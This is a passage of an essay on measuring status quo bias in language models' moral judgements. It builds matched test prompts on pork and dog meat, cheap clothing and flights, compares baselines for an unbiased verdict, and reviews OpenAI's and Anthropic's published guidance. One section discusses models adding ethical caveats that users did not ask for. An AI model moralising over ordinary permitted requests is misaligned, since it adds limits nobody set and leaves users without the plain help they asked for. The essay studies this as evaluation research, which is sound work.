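| Only the Ohio wage is illegal | Breaking a fair law may be wrong in itself | Both workshops pay less than the local minimum |
| Only one seamstress is a compatriot | People may owe more to fellow citizens | The seamstress in Ohio has just moved there from Bangladesh |
| The factory is thousands of miles away | Distance makes it harder to know the conditions | Both women have watched a film of the workshop they buy from |

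After these changes, the two purchases differ mainly in distance and in that one kind is ordinary. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance alone does not change our duty to help someone, and few philosophers have defended the opposite view. If a model still judged the local purchase more harshly, custom would be a likely explanation.

This fix makes the prompt less realistic. Few users have bought a shirt from a workshop across town that has a locked fire door, so a model may treat the prompt as a likely test.

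### A test pair for energy

A return flight from London to New York produces about 986 kg of carbon dioxide (CO2) per passenger, according to figures from the German organisation Atmosfair that the *Guardian* published in 2019. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel produces 3.16 kg of CO2, so each passenger's share is about 312 kg of fuel. In the hypothetical rare practice, a man bolts his old jet engine to a trailer and burns 312 kg of fuel in an empty desert because he enjoys the roar.

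A flight warms the climate more than its carbon dioxide alone would, because aircraft also form clouds from their vapour trails and release other gases at high altitude. The climate scientist David Lee and his co-authors estimated in 2021 that aviation as a whole warms the climate about three times as fast as its carbon dioxide alone would. Using that average, the man would have to burn about 940 kg to match the flight. At €300 a tonne, the damage from the flight is about €300 if we count only the carbon dioxide and €900 if we triple it to include the other effects. The prompt can avoid the problem by stating that the two weekends have the same effect on the climate.

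Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) seems to excuse both people. He imagined driving a petrol-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday and looked for a moral principle that would make it wrong, but rejected every one he considered. Global warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and he argued that the drive leaves nobody worse off. In his view, people's real obligation is to press governments to act.

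John Nolt reached a very different result in 2011 by dividing up the total harm. He estimated that an average American is responsible for about one two-billionth of current and near-term emissions. If those emissions cause serious suffering or death for four billion people over the next thousand years, the average American's share is:

4 billion ÷ 2 billion = 2 people

By the same method, if a lifetime's emissions come to 1,600 tonnes (20 tonnes a year for 80 years), a one-tonne flight accounts for 2 ÷ 1,600, or one 800th, of a person's serious suffering or death. The figure of four billion victims is a rough guess, and with 400 million the share would be one 8,000th.

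Sinnott-Armstrong and Nolt disagree mainly about what to count. Sinnott-Armstrong asks what would change if one person stayed at home, while Nolt divides the total harm among everyone who contributes to it. An average share can be large even if most single trips change nothing, as in the dispute over one shopper's chicken. The disagreement hardly matters for a test of status quo bias, because neither calculation distinguishes the passenger from the man with the engine.

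| View | Flight | Jet engine |
|---|---|---|
| One person's emissions make no difference | No harm | No harm |
| Each person bears a share of the total harm | A small share | The same small share |
| Only unusual acts count as causes of harm | Not a cause | A cause |

The last row comes from another part of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument. He held that we shouldn't call an act a cause of harm if it isn't unusual and the person doesn't intend the harm. By that rule, the man with the engine is responsible for a little global warming and the passenger isn't, only because many people fly and hardly anyone runs a jet engine for fun. The rule may be sensible for deciding whom to blame, but it excuses an act for being common. If a model relied on this rule, its answer would at least show openly that it treated commonness as an excuse, which is what the test is designed to detect.

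The two weekends differ in ways other than how common they are. People sometimes fly for serious reasons, such as visiting a dying parent, so the comparison should specify that both people only want a weekend's fun. The airliner would probably leave without this passenger, whereas the engine runs only if its owner starts it. To reduce this difference, a researcher could replace the owner with someone who buys a ticket to a show where performers run jet engines. With 300 spectators, the show would have to burn about 94 tonnes of fuel to match the flight's fuel use per person.

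The passenger burns fuel to get somewhere, while the spectator pays to see it burn, and this difference is hard to remove. People may find the spectator's use wasteful even when the pleasure is equal, and someone who considers such waste a moral fault has a reason to judge the spectator more harshly. A weaker version of the pair would replace the show with a pleasure flight that circles for 14 hours and lands where it took off.

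### Common among whom

Flying is common only among some groups of people. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimated in 2020 that about 11% of the world's population flew in 2018, and that at most 4% took an international flight. A London lawyer's ordinary holiday in New York would be extraordinary for most people. Employing someone at home on poor terms, meanwhile, is common in some places. In Hong Kong, several hundred thousand migrants work as live-in domestic helpers and aren't covered by the city's general minimum wage, so both practices in the original labour pair would be common there.

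A frequency stated in the prompt can also affect a model's verdict by implying how rich people are. If nine in ten people in a town buy the cheapest shirts, a reader may infer that the town is poor and its shoppers have little choice, which is a reason for leniency. If nine in ten take long-haul flights, the reader may infer that the town is rich and its people could easily afford to do otherwise. Even a model with no bias towards common practices could therefore judge the shirt buyers more mildly and the flyers more harshly at the same stated frequency.

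Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the user the same income in every version and stating what the alternative would cost. For energy, they also need to say what the user would do instead. Kunkel and colleagues point out that buying an electric car cuts emissions for someone who would otherwise buy a petrol one, but not for someone who has always cycled.

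## What an unbiased baseline would mean

Suppose a model accepts eating pork and rejects eating dog, although the animals are farmed identically and both meats are legal. The model is biased only if an unbiased one would answer differently. There are at least six accounts of what an unbiased model would do. Four set a standard for the model's verdict. The other two, even-handed reporting and fitting the context, set a standard for its reply, which it could meet without giving a verdict.

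### Consistency

The least demanding account is that a judgement shouldn't change when only the frequency of the practice changes. If *V* is how acceptable the model rates something, then:

*V*(eating dog where 90% do) = *V*(eating dog where 10% do)

The same must hold for pork. The equation doesn't require equal ratings for pork and dog, so the model can still reject eating dog for a reason other than frequency, such as that dogs are companions. A researcher can then describe a country where families keep dogs as pets and 90% of adults also eat dog from farms. The model should still reject eating dog, since dogs are companions there too, and it fails if it now accepts the practice.

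People who disagree about meat can agree on this standard, and OpenAI already asks for something close to it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. In its example, Mike and Maria submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem and must get the same score. Their proofs match word for word, whereas anyone comparing pork with dog must first decide which differences matter.

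Consistency is too easy to achieve. A model that condemns eating anything, even carrots, gives verdicts that don't depend on how common a practice is, and so does a model that excuses everything, including what Fred did to his puppies. Failing a consistency test is therefore evidence of a fault, but passing one doesn't show that a model judges well.

### Average opinion

Another possible baseline is what most people think. If most Americans accept eating pork and reject eating dog, a model that does the same is scored as correct on both. The measurement then misses any bias that Americans share, as happens in benchmarks with consensus labels.

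Public opinion has some merits as a baseline. An AI company has no mandate to tell a billion people what to eat, and outsiders can at least check what the public thinks. The majority may also be right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost always right. If each has a 55% chance, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time. But people mostly learn what is acceptable to eat from their parents, who learned it from theirs, so their judgments aren't independent. If all 1,001 voters copied one person's view, the majority would be right only 55% of the time.

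The main objection to using public opinion as the standard is that it varies over time and between countries. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A model built to match public opinion would have condemned those marriages at the start of that period and approved of them at the end. It would also have to give different answers in different countries. In Pakistan, where most people are Muslims and Islam forbids pork, the model would be mistaken if it judged eating pork acceptable.

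A developer who wanted to follow local opinion would also find that models estimate it more accurately for some populations than for others. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 with two international surveys. One covered 19 topics, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, in 55 countries, and the other covered eight topics in 39 countries. Each model was prompted to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable "in that culture", and give a score from −1 to 1. On the larger survey, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with people's answers. Across all the models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

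Those correlations measure how well a model orders countries and topics, but not whether its ratings are too high or too low overall. A model that rated everything 0.3 points too acceptable could still have a correlation of 1. Neither survey includes questions about meat, cheap clothing or flying. The models were also judging by the standards of a named culture, so the results don't show how they would answer if asked for their own view.

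Earlier models did much worse. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested five small ones, including two versions of GPT-2, and found that they understated the differences between countries. The variance of their scores was at most 0.021 on the larger survey's topics, compared with 0.075 for people. But the models' scores came from word probabilities, so the two scales may not be strictly comparable.

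The population could be chosen by the user's language. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six leading models for their own ratings in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Some questions were about acts whose wrongness may depend on how well a country's institutions work, such as paying an official informally to get a permit. When the prompts stated this openly, ratings differed between languages no more than for private dilemmas, such as deceiving a friend. When the prompts only hinted at it, ratings differed more than for the private dilemmas, with Danish and Japanese answers stricter on some scenarios than Hindi and Bengali ones. But the main planned comparison, between hinting and stating, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

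Mandarin didn't fit the pattern. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues in which leading models, including Chinese ones, gave moral answers closer to Western than to Chinese opinion even when prompted in Mandarin. A developer who relied on the prompt's language to elicit local opinion would therefore often fail to get it.

It can also be reasonable to judge the same practice differently in different countries. Where officials hold back every permit until someone pays them, paying is easier to excuse because there may be no honest way to get a permit, not because bribes are common there.

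### Opinion after reflection

Average opinion includes the views of people who have never thought about the question. A more demanding baseline is what people would conclude if they knew the facts, had heard the best arguments and had time to think. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a version of this baseline in 1952, in which the right verdict is the one a fully informed and impartial observer would reach.

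Nobody knows how the model that accepts pork and rejects dog would score under this standard. Informed people might decide that pigs suffer as dogs do and reject both meats, or they might accept both. They might also still think that companionship with dogs justifies the distinction. The standard is attractive because it explains how the majority of 1958 could be wrong about marriage, but nobody can observe what people would conclude after reflection, so anyone can claim that reflection would favour their own view.

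Researchers can observe small amounts of reflection. In a study published in 2020 by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, 1,332 university students read and discussed material on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. That suggests reflection makes people more critical of the practice, but the assigned article argued for vegetarianism. Researchers could approximate reflection more fairly by assigning the best article on each side and asking about dog meat as well.

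People may not all reach the same verdict, even after reflection. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that moral disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding, which would end if we discovered an objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members still want different things. If they are right, a vegetarian and a pig farmer could both reflect for years and still disagree, and the baseline would be a range of verdicts.

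### Weighing moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each a credence, meaning a probability of being correct, and take a weighted average. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In its simplest form:

expected value of an act = sum over theories of (credence × value the theory gives the act)

The credences and values below are invented.

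| View | Credence | Eating pork | Eating dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using animals for food is acceptable | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Animal suffering counts heavily | 25% | −40 | −40 |
| Only companion species have a strong claim | 15% | 0 | −40 |
| **Expected value** | | **−10** | **−16** |

With these numbers, eating dog is somewhat worse than eating pork. An unbiased model would rate it slightly lower, so a model that strongly condemned eating dog but found little wrong with eating pork would be exaggerating the difference. The method doesn't require certainty about any theory, which suits a dispute in which several views have serious defenders.

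The difference of 6 comes entirely from the view that distinguishes the two animals (15% × 40). If the suffering view's values were ten times as large, pork's score would fall to −100 and dog's to −106, but the difference would still be 6. A researcher who only wants to know how differently a model should treat the two meats can therefore ignore every view that treats them alike.

The numbers are hard to choose. Philosophers have no agreed way to put the values of rival theories on one scale, and the tenfold change above shows how much the result depends on that scale. The credences are open to the same bias as the verdicts. If a researcher set them by counting how many people hold each view, a common practice would score well because many people defend it.

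### Reporting the dispute

A model could also describe the disagreement fairly without judging. By that standard, the model would be at fault on both meats, because it took sides on both. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wants its models to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it wants them to clearly call slavery, genocide and other violations of fundamental rights wrong. OpenAI accepts that this makes its models neutral about some things that people find immoral, because the assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

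The rule can be applied only after someone has decided which questions are in dispute. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply begins "Absolutely!", and OpenAI faults an alternative that brings up marginalised communities and the work still to be done. If a user asks whether it's OK to eat pork, the model has to decide whether to treat the question like the one about euthanasia or the one about Independence Day. Eating pork is as ordinary to most Americans as celebrating Independence Day, so a model could easily choose the cheerful answer. If it then treated eating dog meat as a serious moral question, it would show status quo bias while following the rule as it understood it.

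Deciding how much space each side gets raises a similar problem. OpenAI wants attention to be proportional to a view's acceptance and to the evidence for it. If acceptance alone set the proportions, and 90% of people accepted pork and 10% accepted dog, a 100-word answer would divide like this:

| | Words in defence | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| Pork | 90 | 10 |
| Dog | 10 | 90 |

The farms are identical and most of the arguments are the same, but readers would come away with opposite impressions. Weighing the quality of the arguments would narrow the gap. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion, criticized the first Model Spec because popular opinion seemed to determine both which views got attention and which were treated as true. It recommended that models separate factual claims from value judgements instead of merely presenting two sides. For pork, a model would state how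 the pigs live as a fact, however many people worry about it, and present only the question of whether it matters as disputed.

### Fitting the context

Leibo and colleagues would judge a chatbot by whether its behaviour is appropriate to its setting. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent should behave differently, just as people act differently with friends and at the office. Among strangers, norms determine what is appropriate. They call a behaviour normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it or discourages the alternative.

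By this standard, a barbecue company's chatbot in Texas could help with cooking pork but object to cooking dog, while a chatbot for a university ethics course should be ready to question both. The standard fits how people behave, since it is rude for a dinner guest to describe the slaughterhouse while the host carves the meat, even if the description is accurate.

But the guest is rude partly because everyone else at the table eats pork. Norms like this permit the silence that a test for status quo bias is meant to detect. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what communities find appropriate is often arbitrary and that it can "stabilize bad behavior". They also hold that one person acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers, though collective action can. A model that talks to a billion people is hard to classify as an individual or a collective, because if it mentioned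 the pig in every pork recipe, it might change the norm by which its behaviour is judged.

### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI replaced the 2025 Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It also adds defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). These defaults bring it closer to the standard of fitting the context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

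One passage he quotes from the new version gives reflection a limited role. A model may point out overlooked consequences and help users think again, for instance before they send an angry email. It mustn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model could mention how pigs live if that might matter to the user, but expecting her to become a vegetarian one day wouldn't justify swapping the pork for lentils.

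OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version of its model guidelines (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Testing ChatGPT today would therefore show little about whether the new rules are biased.

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. Askell and Carlsmith use "good values" to mean genuine care combined with practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct values, and they want Claude to show judgement under moral uncertainty and disagreement. They concede that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rules. That makes an outside test more useful, since there is no rule about when to mention the pig that a pork recipe could be checked against.

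Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a rough standard from the constitution, the hope that people across ethical traditions would recognise Claude's conduct as sensible and "culturally savvy". A Methodist in Texas might find it sensible to accept eating pork and reject eating dog, but a Jain would reject both. Lawfare objects that the constitution's values are "aggressively" Western, centred on the self-determining individual.

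### Whether a caveat would be allowed

One user might ask for a pulled pork recipe, another for the cheapest plain T-shirt, and a third for a weekend flight to Lisbon, all without asking about ethics.

OpenAI's 2025 examples mostly weigh against adding an ethical caveat. OpenAI faults one answer to a user deciding whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder because it presses the ethical case for adoption, and a moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons to use a breeder. The approved answer still mentions that adoption can save a life, but that user had asked which option was better. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* notes that another example helps someone start a tobacco company without raising any ethical questions. It's hard to see why someone buying a T-shirt should get a caveat if that person doesn't.

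One of OpenAI's 2025 rules, however, is that models should be open about the possible side effects of their advice, particularly those that the request doesn't make obvious. The rule fits the flight best, because a model can give its emissions in kilograms without moralising. The model usually won't know which factory made the T-shirt. The pork buyer already knows that a pig died, though perhaps not how it lived. But the rule may be meant only for practical side effects, such as a change to the user's files, and OpenAI's examples don't show whether it covers harm to pigs or garment workers.

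Anthropic's document leaves more to the model's judgment, since it discourages unrequested moralising but lists animal welfare among the things to weigh. It would probably allow a short factual remark in all three cases without requiring one in any of them.

The six baselines give different answers too.

| Baseline | When a caveat on the pork recipe is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Consistency | When an equally harmful rare practice would get one |
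| Average opinion | When most people would think the remark called for |
| Opinion after reflection | When the user would, on reflection, have wanted to know |
| Weighing moral theories | When the expected good of the remark exceeds the annoyance |
| Reporting the dispute | When it describes the disagreement without taking a side |
| Fitting the context | When the setting invites it, as on an animal charity's website |

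Some of these answers would be different for pork than for the flight or the T-shirt. For example, most people may accept a line about emissions in flight search results, where many booking sites already show one, but object to a line about slaughter in a recipe.

### Moralising and the bias towards reform

A model can also err in the opposite direction by raising moral concerns too often. Few people want a paragraph on farming every time they ask a chatbot about a sandwich, and users who learn to skip its moral remarks may also skip a warning that their pork is undercooked. A person on a tight budget who needs a shirt for a job interview gains little from hearing about working conditions in Bangladeshi garment factories.

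The larger worry is how many people a caveat could influence. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users asked for a meat recipe each week, and a caveat changed one mind in a hundred, it would change 120,000 minds a week. That would be welcome if the caveat were right, but if it expressed a minority view that turned out to be mistaken, a single company would have spread the mistake faster than any preacher could, to people who had asked only for a recipe.

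The tests for status quo bias can also detect a bias towards reform, which gives an effect with the opposite sign. This is a tendency to favour change, or to judge common practices harshly, beyond what the reasons support. If a model rates eating an imaginary animal at 70 when 90% of people do it and at 55 when 10% do, the commonness effect is +15. If the ratings are reversed, the effect is −15, and the model is harsher on the practice because it is common. As with leniency, some of this harshness may be reasonable, since a few harms grow worse when many people cause them.

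The reversal test has a mirror image as well. If *V*(*x*) is now how good the consequences are when a country eats *x* kg of meat per person a year, and *d* is a small change, a model that favours change for its own sake would accept both of these:

- *V*(*x* − *d*) > *V*(*x*)
- *V*(*x* + *d*) > *V*(*x*)

A model might support a cut from 80 to 75 kg to spare animals and, in another session, a rise to 85 kg to help farmers. Both answers can be right only if the present level is worse than the levels on either side, which would be as surprising a coincidence as its being better than both. The researcher should also ask in a third session whether to stay at 80 kg. A model that approves of that too is probably just agreeing with whatever the user proposes.

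Comparing a model with the public is a less reliable way to find either bias. Suppose a model rates the acceptability of eating factory-farmed pork at 50 out of 100, the public's average is 75, and informed reflection would bring people to 40. The model is 25 points too harsh judged against the public's average, but 10 points too lenient judged against informed reflection. When models are greener than the German public or less speciesist than the average person, critics can therefore call the difference a bias towards reform and supporters can call it progress without either group misreading the data.

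### What measurement can settle

Some findings hold whichever moral view is right, while the conclusions people want to draw from them often don't.

| Researchers can measure | Measurement leaves open |
|---|---|
| How far a verdict moves when only the stated frequency changes | How much of that movement a good reason would justify |
| How many more caveats dog recipes get than pork recipes | Whether dogs have a special claim |
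| How far a model's ratings are from those of a named population in a given year | Whether that population is right |
| Whether replies follow the developer's published rules | Whether the rules are good ones |
| Whether a model applies its stated reason when customs are reversed | Whether the reason is sound |

The left-hand column still requires choices about what the prompt holds constant and which sentences count as a caveat. But a vegetarian and a pig farmer could agree on those choices before seeing any results, and would then have to accept the same numbers. They could still want opposite corrections to the model, because the commonness effect would fall to zero either if the model rated pork lower when it is common or if it rated pork higher when it is rare.
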